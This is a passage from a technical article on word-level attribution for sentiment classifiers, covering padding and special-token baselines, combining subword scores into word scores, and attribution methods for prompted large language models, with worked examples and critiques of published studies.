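Treating all special tokens alike can also remove real evidence. Seldon's code keeps [UNK] in the baseline along with [CLS] and [SEP], but [UNK] replaces a word that someone wrote. The IMDB data in the tutorial contains only the 10,000 most common words, and one negative review includes the phrase "his performance was quite [UNK]" about an actor. The missing word was probably an adjective expressing a clear opinion. The model receives only a marker for an unfamiliar word, but even that could affect the prediction, and the method always gives it a score of zero because it is the same in the input and the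 baseline.

For Shapley values, keeping special tokens fixed mainly saves computation. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) calculate that 20 random orders of 512 tokens take 10,240 runs of the model. In their experiments, they treat all special tokens, including padding, as a single feature. If only 100 of the 512 positions held words, grouping the rest would reduce the runs to about 2,020. The grouped feature scores zero anyway, because their baseline leaves those tokens unchanged.

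With default settings, it can be unclear which token the baseline contains. Captum's *Utilities* describes a text input whose baseline defaults to index 0, "commonly used for unknown token", but in BERT's vocabulary index 0 is [PAD]. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset* also uses a row of zeros, which represents padding in that dataset, and warns that other tokenizers number their tokens differently.

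### Scoring one sentence at several lengths

No published study seems to have measured how word scores change with the padded length of a text. The nearest experiment, in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023), used time series. It placed the same window of data at the top, middle or bottom of a larger frame, filled the rest with random noise, and compared how integrated gradients ranked the points within the window. On three of the datasets, Kendall's τ between the rankings was between 0.77 and 0.92 for an LSTM, but only between 0.03 and 0.20 for a transformer. The effect on text may well be smaller, because constant filler gives a model less to react to than random noise, but the result is a good reason to check.

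The check takes a few minutes:

1. Choose a short sentence and pad it to several lengths, such as 16, 64 and 256 tokens. Run each version separately, at full numerical precision.
2. For each length, record the log-odds of the sentence, the log-odds of the baseline, and the raw score of every word before any rescaling.
3. Switch off the mask, if there is one, and repeat. If nothing moves even then, the test may not be changing the padding at all.

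Some difference from rounding is normal. At full precision, Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size alone moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. With bf16, a common low-precision number format, one probability moved by 56.7 points, so someone testing at low precision could mistake rounding error for an effect of padding.

If the sentence's log-odds change with padding length, the padding is affecting the model through a missing mask, the final averaging step or the position numbers. If only the baseline's log-odds change, the baseline probably contains a different number of visible [PAD] tokens at each length. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurements, the output on an all-[PAD] input was 0.43 higher at 100 tokens than at 50. If the output for a sentence stayed the same, its scores would have to sum to 0.43 less at 100 tokens.

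Stable scores are reassuring only if the classifier still works. Kasa and colleagues renumbered the token positions in fifteen fine-tuned GPT-2 models without retraining them. The padding effect almost vanished, but five of the models began predicting the same class for every text.

For a model that masks padding properly, explaining each text without padding avoids most of these problems. But if a classifier has no mask and always runs on texts padded to 256 tokens, its predictions depend on the padding, and scores computed on the unpadded text would explain a prediction that the classifier never makes in use.

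## Subwords: from scores on pieces to scores on words

Subword splitting turns one word into several tokens, each with its own score. If "unwatchable" is split into three tokens, their scores have to be combined to show how much the word mattered. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which introduces an attribution library for text-generating models, calls this kind of step "fundamental but often overlooked". Different ways of combining the scores can reverse the order of two words in a heat-map.

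### How tokenizers split words

The most common splitting algorithms are byte-pair encoding (BPE) and WordPiece, which BERT uses. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Both start with single characters and repeatedly join two neighbouring units into a new one until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. BPE joins the pair that occurs most often in the training text. WordPiece divides each pair's count by the product of its parts' counts and joins the pair with the highest result, which favours parts that seldom occur apart. Suppose one pair occurs 100 times and its parts occur 1,000 times each, while another pair occurs 50 times and its parts occur 50 and 60 times. BPE would join the first pair and WordPiece the second.

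To split a new text, BPE starts from characters and repeats its merges in the order in which it learned them. WordPiece looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts it off, and does the same with the remainder. It splits "unwatchable" into "un", "##watch" and "##able" if those are the longest matches in the vocabulary. The ## marks a piece that continues a word.

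Frequent words tend to get a token of their own because the tokenizer's training merges all their letters before the vocabulary is full. Rare words are left in pieces. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) grouped pairs of words by whether BERT's tokenizer splits neither, one or both. Among nouns with a single meaning, the average frequency (on a logarithmic scale) was about 5,600 per billion words when neither noun was split and about 35 when both were. Many vivid adjectives in film reviews are rare, so some of the words that express the strongest opinions are probably split into the most pieces.

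Subword pieces do not always correspond to meaningful parts of a word. Garí Soler and colleagues give the example of "hitchhiking", which is split into "hitch", "##hi" and "##king", although its meaning is unrelated to "king".

### Sum, mean, maximum or first piece

Suppose a method gives "un" a score of 0.1, "##watch" 0.5, "##able" 0.2 and the unsplit word "dull" 0.4. All other tokens score zero, and the output is 1.2 higher on the review than on the baseline.

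| Rule | "unwatchable" | "dull" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pieces | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Highest piece | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the pieces | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| First piece | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Unwatchable" is the most important word under the sum and the maximum, while "dull" is the most important under the average and the first token's score. Researchers use all four rules. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up SHAP values, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues average fine-grained scores over each spoken word in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). Sarti and colleagues use the first token's score for Turkish job titles with more than one token.

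Only the sum preserves completeness. Each token belongs to exactly one word, so the word totals add up to the same number as the token scores. Yağız and Horasan (2026) prove this in *Beyond the Token* for any grouping that uses every token exactly once, with special tokens such as [CLS] as groups of their own. Barring coincidences, the other rules lose part of the total whenever a word has several pieces with non-zero scores. The sum is therefore the natural choice for integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP, which are meant to divide up a total.

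Taking the maximum can also mislead when scores can be negative. If a word's pieces score −0.6 and +0.1 for the positive class, the maximum is +0.1, so the word appears to support the positive class even though it mostly counts against it. Using the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign kept, avoids this.

The case for summing is weaker for gradient norms, which don't divide up anything. If the three scores for "unwatchable" are L2 norms, their sum of 0.8 is the fastest rate at which the output can change when each piece's embedding may move the same small distance. If the three embeddings have to share that distance, the rate is √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.55. Either figure is a reasonable measure of the word's sensitivity, but the sum grows faster with the number of pieces. Norms are never negative, so small, meaningless ones add up instead of canceling. Three pieces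 with 0.15 each would outrank "dull", and since rare words have more pieces, summing tends to push them up the list. The mean removes this advantage but lowers the score of a word whose evidence is in one piece.

Software also has to combine the scores for each embedding's dimensions into one number, and the result can depend on whether it does this before or after merging the pieces into words. Sarti and colleagues describe merging the pieces first. If two pieces have gradients (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4), each has an L2 norm of 0.5, so taking norms first and then adding gives 1.0. Adding the gradients first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of zero. The order makes no difference when both steps are plain sums, as is usual for integrated gradients.

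Word boundaries can be hard to find. *Explaining News Bias Detection* encountered run-together words such as "tuesdayquoting" and "nationalismfueled", and its clean-up step turned "dmnboasted" into "boasted". If clean-up discards some letters, their score has to be reassigned, or the word scores will no longer add up to the original total.

Merging the scores of a word's pieces discards information. Hong and colleagues show a prompt in which "Catalonia" is split into "Catal" and "onia", and argue that a high score on one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. A developer may want to see that detail, but a reader of a film review probably doesn't.

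### Places in a top-*k* list

Many experiments use only the *k* highest-scoring tokens, or the top 20%. In the example, the top three tokens are "##watch", "dull" and "##able", so "unwatchable" takes two of the three places. If the review also contained "slow" with a score of 0.15, a user who asked for the three most important words would see only "unwatchable" and "dull".

This also affects tests that hide the top-scored tokens. Hiding the top two removes "dull" completely but leaves "un" and "##able" in place, which may let the classifier infer that the missing word was an insult. Hiding a given number of tokens is therefore a different test from hiding the same number of words, and a fair comparison between methods has to use one unit throughout.

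*Learning to Explain* handles this by working at the word level. In training, if any piece of a word has a positive label, all its pieces get one. In evaluation, each word's score is the maximum over its pieces. The paper says this makes the evaluation independent of how the methods' tokens divide the words. Every method is scored on the same list of words, but a split word still has more chances to score highly. If a method highlighted each token at random with probability 0.2, and a word counted as highlighted when any of its pieces was, an unsplit word would be highlighted 20% of the time and a three-piece word 49% of the time.

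### Grouping before scoring

The alternative is to treat the word as one unit from the start and remove or keep all its pieces together. For methods that remove tokens, this can give a different score from merging the pieces' scores afterwards, even if they are merged by adding them up.

Suppose one word is split into pieces *a* and *b*, another word *c* is a single token, and the output is 1 when all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. When the tokens arrive one at a time, the last to arrive gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, and the split word's pieces add up to ⅔. If *a* and *b* arrive together, there are only two units, and the split word and *c* each get ½.

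| Method | Score each token, then add | Score the word as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the split word | ⅔ | ½ |
| Shapley value of *c* | ⅓ | ½ |
| Leave-one-out score of the split word | 2 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of *c* | 1 | 1 |

With Shapley values, splitting a word into pieces shifts credit to that word from its neighbour. Suppose "not" reverses the meaning of a word that the model recognises only when all its pieces are present. "Not" gets half the credit for their joint effect when the word is a single token but only a quarter when it has three pieces, although it reverses the meaning in both cases.

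Leave-one-out can also understate a word's importance, as it did with "dull" and "tedious". If removing any one piece of a word barely changes the classifier's output, the pieces' scores add up to almost zero.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compare the two procedures for Shapley values in general. They prove that the results are the same if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they fill in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. With a fixed placeholder such as [MASK], the first condition is enough. But that condition means that no word affects the contribution of any other, which is false for a classifier that classifies "not bad" correctly.

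Adding up the scores of a word's pieces can give the same result as scoring the word as a unit, even when words interact. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) works out the difference by splitting the output into the effects of single features and the interactions between them. Each interaction is divided equally among the features involved. If one piece of a word interacts with one other word, the piece gets half of the interaction, and the whole word also gets half when scored as a unit. The two procedures differ only when an interaction involves at least two pieces of the same word and something outside it. Such interactions are probably common, because a model often needs several pieces to identify a word before it can combine the word with its context.

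Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up individual scores afterwards, since the totals aren't proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute.

With integrated gradients, a word split into three pieces gets the same score whether the user treats the pieces as three units or one. The method's straight-line path moves all the pieces from the baseline to the review at the same rate, so the word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores in both cases.

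The choice hardly mattered in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), which scores the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Summing the token scores in each example gave nearly the same results as replacing the example's token embeddings with their average and scoring that single vector, except for gradient times input on one task. Using the maximum instead of the sum also left the overall trend unchanged. But the paper scored whole examples, and finding the right example in a prompt is a coarser task than ranking the words of a review.

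### Deletions that change the split

Removing a piece is less simple than removing a word, because the remaining tokens may differ from those the tokenizer would produce for the remaining text. Deleting the token "un" from "unwatchable" leaves "##watch" and "##able", but deleting the letters "un" and running the tokenizer again gives "watch" and "##able". The vocabulary has separate entries for "watch" and "##watch", each with its own embedding, so the classifier receives different inputs for what looks like the same edit. Deleting "##watch" leaves "un" and "##able", which spell "unable". A tokenizer would normally produce "unable" as a single token, so the model may never have seen it split this way.

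Deleting whole words is safer, at least for BERT, whose tokenizer separates words at spaces and punctuation before it splits any of them. GPT-2 and RoBERTa include the preceding space in a word's token. Deleting "A" and the space after it from "A dull film" therefore gives "dull" a different vocabulary index, because no space precedes it anymore. Lesci and colleagues mention a related problem with truncated text, whose tokens may not match the first tokens of the full text.

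Splitting the same word into different tokens can by itself alter a model's output. Lesci and colleagues estimate how much more probability a language model gives a string of letters when the string has its own token than when it is split in two. They compare strings that narrowly made it into the vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed. The probability was up to 17 times as high in small models and about 2.7 times as high in a model with 850 million parameters. These figures estimate the effect of training a model with the token rather than without it, and they concern the probability of generating a string, not its sentiment, so they don't show how far a classifier's output would move. But a leave-one-out score that also changes a neighbour's tokens measures more than the loss of one word.

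The simplest precaution is to tokenize the review once and then replace all of a word's tokens together, which leaves the other tokens unchanged. Methods that edit the text and retokenize it, as LIME's software does, should at least check whether the remaining words still have the same indices.

### Whole words in speech

The best evidence for grouping first is from speech, where the problem is more severe. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model, wav2vec2, with nine random seeds on each of three tasks: identifying the speaker, identifying the speaker's gender, and identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. They assumed that models this similar rely on similar parts of a recording, so a reliable attribution method should highlight the same parts for all nine. They measured how much the top 20% of scores overlapped between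 each pair of models.

Without merging, the overlap was mostly below 0.6. Averaging the scores over each word didn't help, even on the spoken commands, where a few words determine the answer. Silencing whole words instead made the overlap on the commands much higher, though less so for location than for action and object. The overlap didn't become consistently high for speaker or gender, which a model can recognise from cues throughout the recording.

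The likely reason is that silencing a tiny slice of sound barely changes the output, so the scores are mostly noise, and averaging them doesn't recover the effect of a larger deletion. Particular words matter in sentiment classification, as they do in the command tasks. But grouping first would probably help less with text, because a 0.4-second word had 40 slices of 10 milliseconds each, while "unwatchable" has three pieces that each carry some information. Shen and colleagues also measured agreement between models rather than faithfulness, and nine models could agree on wrong scores.

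### Turkish morphemes

In Turkish, a whole word can be too large a unit to score. Yağız and Horasan give the example "yapamayacakmış", which means "reportedly, he will not be able to do it". The negation is only one part of the word, so one score for the whole word can't show whether the classifier used it. Their method, MAFEX, scores morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammar.

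MAFEX runs a Turkish grammar program to find the morphemes, then adds up the integrated-gradients scores of each morpheme's tokens. For example, the tokens of "gelemedim" ("I could not come") are "gel", "e", "me" and "dim". MAFEX adds the scores of "e" and "me" because together they form "eme", which expresses inability. It then replaces each morpheme's tokens with a baseline token such as [PAD] and records the drop in probability. The final score is 0.7 times the summed score plus 0.3 times the drop.

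Yağız and Horasan tested it on 20 examples, each with one morpheme marked as the key to the prediction, and counted how often the top-scoring unit was the marked one. These are averages over four Turkish models:

| Method | Key morpheme ranked first |
|---|---|
| MAFEX | 91.25% |
| Random grouping of tokens | 55% |
| Integrated gradients on tokens | 13.75% |
| SHAP on tokens | 8.75% |
| DeepLIFT on tokens | 8.75% |

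MAFEX scores far higher than the token methods, but the random-grouping control casts doubt on what that gap measures. The control merges tokens into groups with arbitrary boundaries, yet it still scores four times as high as the best token method. More than half of MAFEX's advantage over integrated gradients can therefore be obtained without any knowledge of Turkish grammar.

The token results are also suspiciously low. According to the paper, each example has only two to four morphemes, so picking one at random would succeed 25% to 50% of the time. Integrated gradients scored 0 out of 20 on two of the models. Even at a 25% success rate, random picking would miss all 20 only about once in 300 runs. A more likely explanation is that the test is almost impossible for token methods to pass. If the marked morpheme is "eme" and the tokens are "e" and "me", neither token matches it, however high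 its score. The paper also reports that special tokens absorbed the gradients in one model. The random grouping scored exactly 55% on all four models, although the models' token scores must have differed.

The comparison doesn't test grouping alone either, because only MAFEX's score includes the deletion of whole morphemes. People chose the key morphemes, so a match with them is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Each model was tested on only 20 examples, so a single example changes its result by five percentage points. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its conclusion gives 16.25% for the token methods, and it reports MAFEX's lead over random grouping as 33.75 points in one place and 36.25 in another.

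Adding up token scores by morpheme is still a good idea for a language like Turkish. It preserves the total score and takes little computation. But it can't split tokens, so it can't separate the scores of a root and its negation if the tokenizer puts both in one token.

### Heavier splitting and faithfulness

If splitting words into pieces makes attribution scores less faithful, scores should be less faithful in languages whose words a tokenizer splits into more pieces. *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests that very fine tokenization may limit how well a method can recover faithful token scores, but does not test this.

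In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention in each text and checked how often these preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, so chance is 50%. The table gives these rates and the number of tokens per character relative to English.

| Language | GPT-2 tokens | GPT-2 win rate | Llama 3.1 tokens | Llama 3.1 win rate | Mistral tokens | Mistral win rate |
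|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.8× | 15.8% | 1.3× | 80.8% | 1.4× | 53.5% |
| German | 2.0× | 49.1% | 1.4× | 39.1% | 1.5× | 65.6% |
| Hindi | 8.1× | 65.4% | 2.5× | 44.6% | 5.0× | 53.1% |
| Chinese | 10.7× | 57.5% | 4.2× | 49.1% | 5.7× | 60.2% |

The results don't show the expected pattern of worse performance with more splitting. GPT-2 did far better on Hindi than on French, although it cut Hindi into many more tokens. Llama 3.1 did best on French, which it split least, but worst on German, which it split almost as little.

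These results don't show that splitting is harmless. Each language had its own collection of texts, and when Basu and Chakraborty translated English reviews into French instead, GPT-2's win rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6%. Another table in the same paper gives 49.0% for GPT-2 on French with the same share of tokens, so the most striking figure in the comparison is uncertain. Tokens per character is also a poor measure of splitting across scripts, because a Chinese word often has only one or two characters. The random sets consist of fragments too, so any harm from fragments may partly cancel out in the win rate.

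Basu and Chakraborty still think that splitting words into many pieces dilutes the scores, and they call tokenization one factor among several. But their results rule out judging a heat-map's faithfulness by the number of pieces alone.

### Models that read bytes

Some models have no learned vocabulary and read text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store characters. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a well-known one. These models read every occurrence of "dull" as the same four bytes, and deleting a neighbouring word can't change them.

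But scores must then be merged for almost every word. "Unwatchable" has 11 bytes instead of three pieces. In the multilingual text in *ByT5*, a subword token averages 4.1 bytes, so a 179-token review would have over 700 units to score. Summed norms would now favour long words rather than rare ones. Single bytes are also poor units for deletion, because removing one letter usually leaves a recognisable typo. In Hindi, each character takes three bytes, and removing one byte leaves invalid text.

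*Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023) computes gradients for ByT5 translation models and takes their L2 norm for each character. It then compares the average importance of byte positions within a word to see whether the models work with words implicitly. The first-piece rule makes sense only if a word's first byte or token represents the rest, so a user would need such a comparison before relying on it.

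Many newer byte models group bytes internally. According to Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, the leading designs compress bytes into word-level units, process those, and expand the result back into bytes. This saves computation, but purely byte-level models were consistently better at character-manipulation tasks. The internal units could be convenient for scoring words, since the model processes each one as a whole. A user would still have to check that the units' boundaries match the words a reader sees.

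## Attribution when a generative model is prompted for the sentiment

A large language model can classify a review without a separate classification head. The user writes a prompt that contains the review and ends in "Sentiment:", and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The classifier's output is the probability of "positive" or "negative". In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tell the model to respond only with the word "Positive" or "Negative", then supply the review. For Llama models, they also add the markers that open the model's turn, because otherwise the next token might not be a label.

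### What the prompt changes

When a generative model is prompted for the sentiment, the words of the instruction also receive scores. The user can keep them in the baseline, as with [CLS] and [SEP], so that only the review's words receive scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. To test attribution scores on film reviews, they remove tokens from the review and leave the rest of the prompt intact.

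The model can also favour one label even without the review. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are +1.5 with the review blanked out and −0.5 with it in place. The final prediction is only slightly negative, but the review's words have to account for the full drop of 2.0. A heat-map should therefore include the starting value.

Blanking out the review is a problem because most generative models have no trained [MASK] token. Researchers usually replace a token's embedding with zeros instead, an input that no text produces.

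Finally, the first few tokens attract attention whatever their content. Attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and many attention heads put the surplus on the opening tokens, known as attention sinks. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can distort integrated gradients. The integration path starts from an entirely zeroed prompt, and near that end the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on the earliest positions, so they dominate the total. In one example, the plain gradient identified "Columbia" as the reason for predicting "liberal", while integrated gradients favoured the opening words. In a sentiment prompt, the opening words usually belong to the instruction rather than the text being classified.

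### Which output to attribute

With only two possible outputs, the probability and the log-odds rank words in the same order, at least for gradients and leave-one-out. A prompted model has thousands of other possible outputs, and the rankings can differ. In this example, a single logit stands for all the other tokens together:

| Prompt | Logit of "positive" | Logit of "negative" | Logit of the rest | Probability of "positive" | Difference between the labels |
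|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Without "moving" in the review | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Without "Sentiment" at the end | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 2 |

"Sentiment" has a leave-one-out score of 0.40 and "moving" has 0.15 when the scores are measured by probability. If they are measured by the difference between the two labels' logits instead, "Sentiment" scores 0 and "moving" scores 1. This is because "Sentiment" makes the model answer with a label, while "moving" makes it choose positive over negative. The logit difference is therefore the measure to use when explaining why the model labels the review positive.

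The logit of "positive" alone isn't a good substitute, since it gives "Sentiment" 2 and "moving" 0.5. Jantsch and colleagues nevertheless attribute a single logit. They avoid the probability because its gradient vanishes when the model is confident, and because any error at the final softmax would spread through the whole network. They acknowledge that their method misses anything that works by suppressing a rival token. A word that only lowers the logit of "negative" would score zero when the logit of "positive" is attributed. The difference between the logits includes that effect and doesn't saturate at the softmax.

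The user must also choose which tokens represent the sentiment. "Positive", "positive" and "positive" with a space before it can be three separate vocabulary entries, and a score for one leaves out the others.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan propose a method called Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients to explain the label's logit:

1. Take the output of an attention layer at the last position, where the model predicts the label. This output is a weighted sum of vectors, one per token.
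2. Compute the gradient of the label's logit with respect to that output, which gives one weight per dimension.
3. Multiply each token's vector by these weights, add up the products, and multiply the sum by the token's attention-based weight.
4. Replace negative results with zero.
5. Add up the results over a chosen number of layers and rescale them.

The product in step 3 resembles the attention weight times polarity of the older LSTM classifiers, with a gradient in place of the final layer's weights. Grad-ELLM computes the attention-based weight without the softmax, which would concentrate nearly all the weight on a few tokens. It rescales the raw match scores between the last position and each token to run from 0 to 1. Step 4 has a drawback for mixed reviews, because it gives a complaint that counts against "positive" the same zero as a word with no effect.

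To test it, Huang and Chan modify two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise zeroes its embedding. Soft-NC does the reverse, so the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to be zeroed. Both measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, relative to the change when the whole input is zeroed.

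Soft-NS and Soft-NC don't compare methods fairly, because a method with generally higher scores keeps more of the text under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores reached 0.132 on Soft-NS, above integrated gradients at 0.089 and close to Grad-ELLM at 0.138.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, with α = ½, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.42 to 0.6. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

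The evaluation compared Grad-ELLM with seven attribution methods and random scores on five datasets, including 2,000 reviews each from IMDB and SST-2. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness across the five datasets. Its sentiment results were much weaker. On SST-2, it beat random scores by only 0.315 to 0.312 on one model and lost to them by 0.431 to 0.466 on the other. The table gives some of the results for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and higher scores are better throughout.

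| Scores | Sufficiency, IMDB | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Comprehensiveness, IMDB | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.735 | 0.676 | 0.211 | 0.334 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.745 | 0.684 | 0.185 | 0.312 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.659 | 0.207 | 0.323 |
| Random | 0.707 | 0.595 | 0.182 | 0.308 |

Plain attention beats Grad-ELLM in every column. It also beat Grad-ELLM on both sentiment datasets and both smaller models when the test deleted tokens in order of importance and counted changed labels. These comparisons somewhat favor Grad-ELLM, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers separately for each model and dataset according to the results. Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage over the slower methods is speed. It takes 0.32 seconds per IMDB review on the 8B model, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients.

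The correction is still worthwhile because it removes an unfair advantage that had made random scores look good, but it doesn't make zeroed embeddings any more natural. The measure also counts any shift in the next-token probabilities, including a shift from both labels to unrelated tokens, as happened when the example prompt lost the word "Sentiment".

### Layer-wise target propagation

Each token in a generative model's vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's final vector. Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) starts from the label's output vector and propagates it backwards through the network. At each layer, it computes the direction in the layer's input that would have raised the logit, treating most of the values from the original run as fixed. This gives each input token its own direction, and the token's score is the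 dot product of that direction with its embedding. LTP takes one forward and one backward pass.

The main difficulty is that these models often multiply two quantities that both depend on the text. Suppose a gate of 2 multiplies a content value of 3, giving 6. Gradient times input credits each factor with 6, a total of 12. LTP gives each factor half, so the credits are 3 and 3 and add up correctly. In attention layers, half of the credit goes to the content that moves between positions and half to the matching that decides where it comes from. A "not" that works by redirecting attention can therefore get credit, unlike in DePass. (The scores still don't add up to the logit exactly, because the treatment of the softmax inside attention layers breaks completeness.)

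Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on 1,000 IMDB reviews of 200 to 500 characters. "Disruption" is the label's probability after zeroing the top-scored tokens, and "recovery" is its probability when only those tokens remain, so a good attribution has low disruption and high recovery. Both scores combine results for several numbers of tokens, apparently as percentages of the original probability, and the total is recovery minus disruption.

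| Method | Disruption, Llama 3.1 8B | Recovery, Llama 3.1 8B | Total, Llama 3.1 8B | Total, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 | 26.3 |
| Attention, average | 79.9 | 91.4 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| Gradient times input | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 | −18.5 |
| DePass | 85.5 | 69.7 | −15.8 | −12.1 |
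| Random | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 | −1.2 |

LTP is far ahead on Llama 3.1 but second to average attention on Llama 2. The four other models in the study were not tested on sentiment, so the evidence for reviews comes from only these two models. The size of LTP's lead on Llama 3.1 is also uncertain, because a later table in the same paper gives it a different total, 38.3, for what appears to be the same model, dataset and settings.

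That later table supports splitting the credit. The total fell from 38.3 to 27.4 when all the credit went to content, and to 6.5 when it all went to gates and attention matching. Words evidently affect the label partly by changing how the model processes other words.

LTP can also explain the difference between the labels, although Jantsch and colleagues did not test this. Its backward steps are linear in the starting vector, so running it once for each label and subtracting the scores gives the same result as starting from the difference between the two output vectors.

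### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes measure how far a tiny change in a token's embedding can move the model's final vector in a chosen direction. If *J*ₜ is the matrix of slopes of the final vector with respect to token *t*'s embedding, and *v* is the direction, the score is the L2 norm of *v*ᵀ*J*ₜ. Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the output vector of one token. This is the L2 norm of that token's logit gradient under a new name.
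- Fisher Scope uses the direction that changes the whole set of next-token probabilities fastest.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices.

Fisher Scope has a convenient property for sentiment prompts. If "positive" has probability *p*, "negative" has the rest, and their output vectors are *w*₊ and *w*₋, the matrix that determines the direction reduces to

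*p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₊ − *w*₋)(*w*₊ − *w*₋)ᵀ

The fastest direction is then *w*₊ − *w*₋, so Fisher Scope ranks words by the gradient of the difference between the labels' logits. This holds only if other tokens have very little probability compared with the less likely label. Because the score is a norm, it does not show whether a word favours "positive" or "negative".

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on predicting the last word of a story passage (the LAMBADA dataset) and of a German-to-English translation. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell after zeroing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input. However, many of the gaps are small, and the Scopes have an advantage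 because the best of three was picked on the same passages used to compare the methods. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, gradient times input −1.28 and random scores −0.26, where more negative is better.

They then repeated the test with a padding token's embedding in place of zeros. The padding stayed visible to attention, so the length and positions did not change. For the Llama and Qwen models, the Scopes still scored better than the other methods. For Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA, the differences nearly vanished. With zeros, Fisher Scope scored −1.67 and integrated gradients −0.69, but with padding tokens the scores were −0.80 and −0.81. A large gap between two methods can therefore depend on what replaces the words.

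Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid end-of-text tokens because these can act as attention sinks, but Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so the padding check has a weakness too.

### Asking the model which words mattered

A generative model can also produce word scores as text. This needs no access to gradients, so it works with commercial models. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from the Stanford treebank. They asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for every word. In one prompt they asked for the label first, and in another the scores first.

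They compared the self-reported scores with leave-one-out and LIME, using ChatGPT's stated confidence as the model's output. These are results for the prompt that asked for the label first:

| Test | Leave-one-out | LIME | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Label changes when the top word goes (higher is better) | 14% | 10% | 7% |

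The self-reported scores did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 extra queries and about 20 minutes per sentence. However, the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, which seems likely because removing a single word seldom changed the stated confidence. The tables also include no random ranking for comparison, so the self-reported scores and LIME could both be poor.

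ChatGPT's scores look more like ratings of each word's tone than measurements of its influence on the label. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 5.7 distinct scores, or 2.7 when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and most scores were round numbers. For a sentence beginning "It's never a good sign", ChatGPT gave "good" +0.8 and "never" −0.5, then labeled the sentence negative. The prompt defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive sentiment, much like the treebank's word labels, which encouraged ChatGPT to rate tone.

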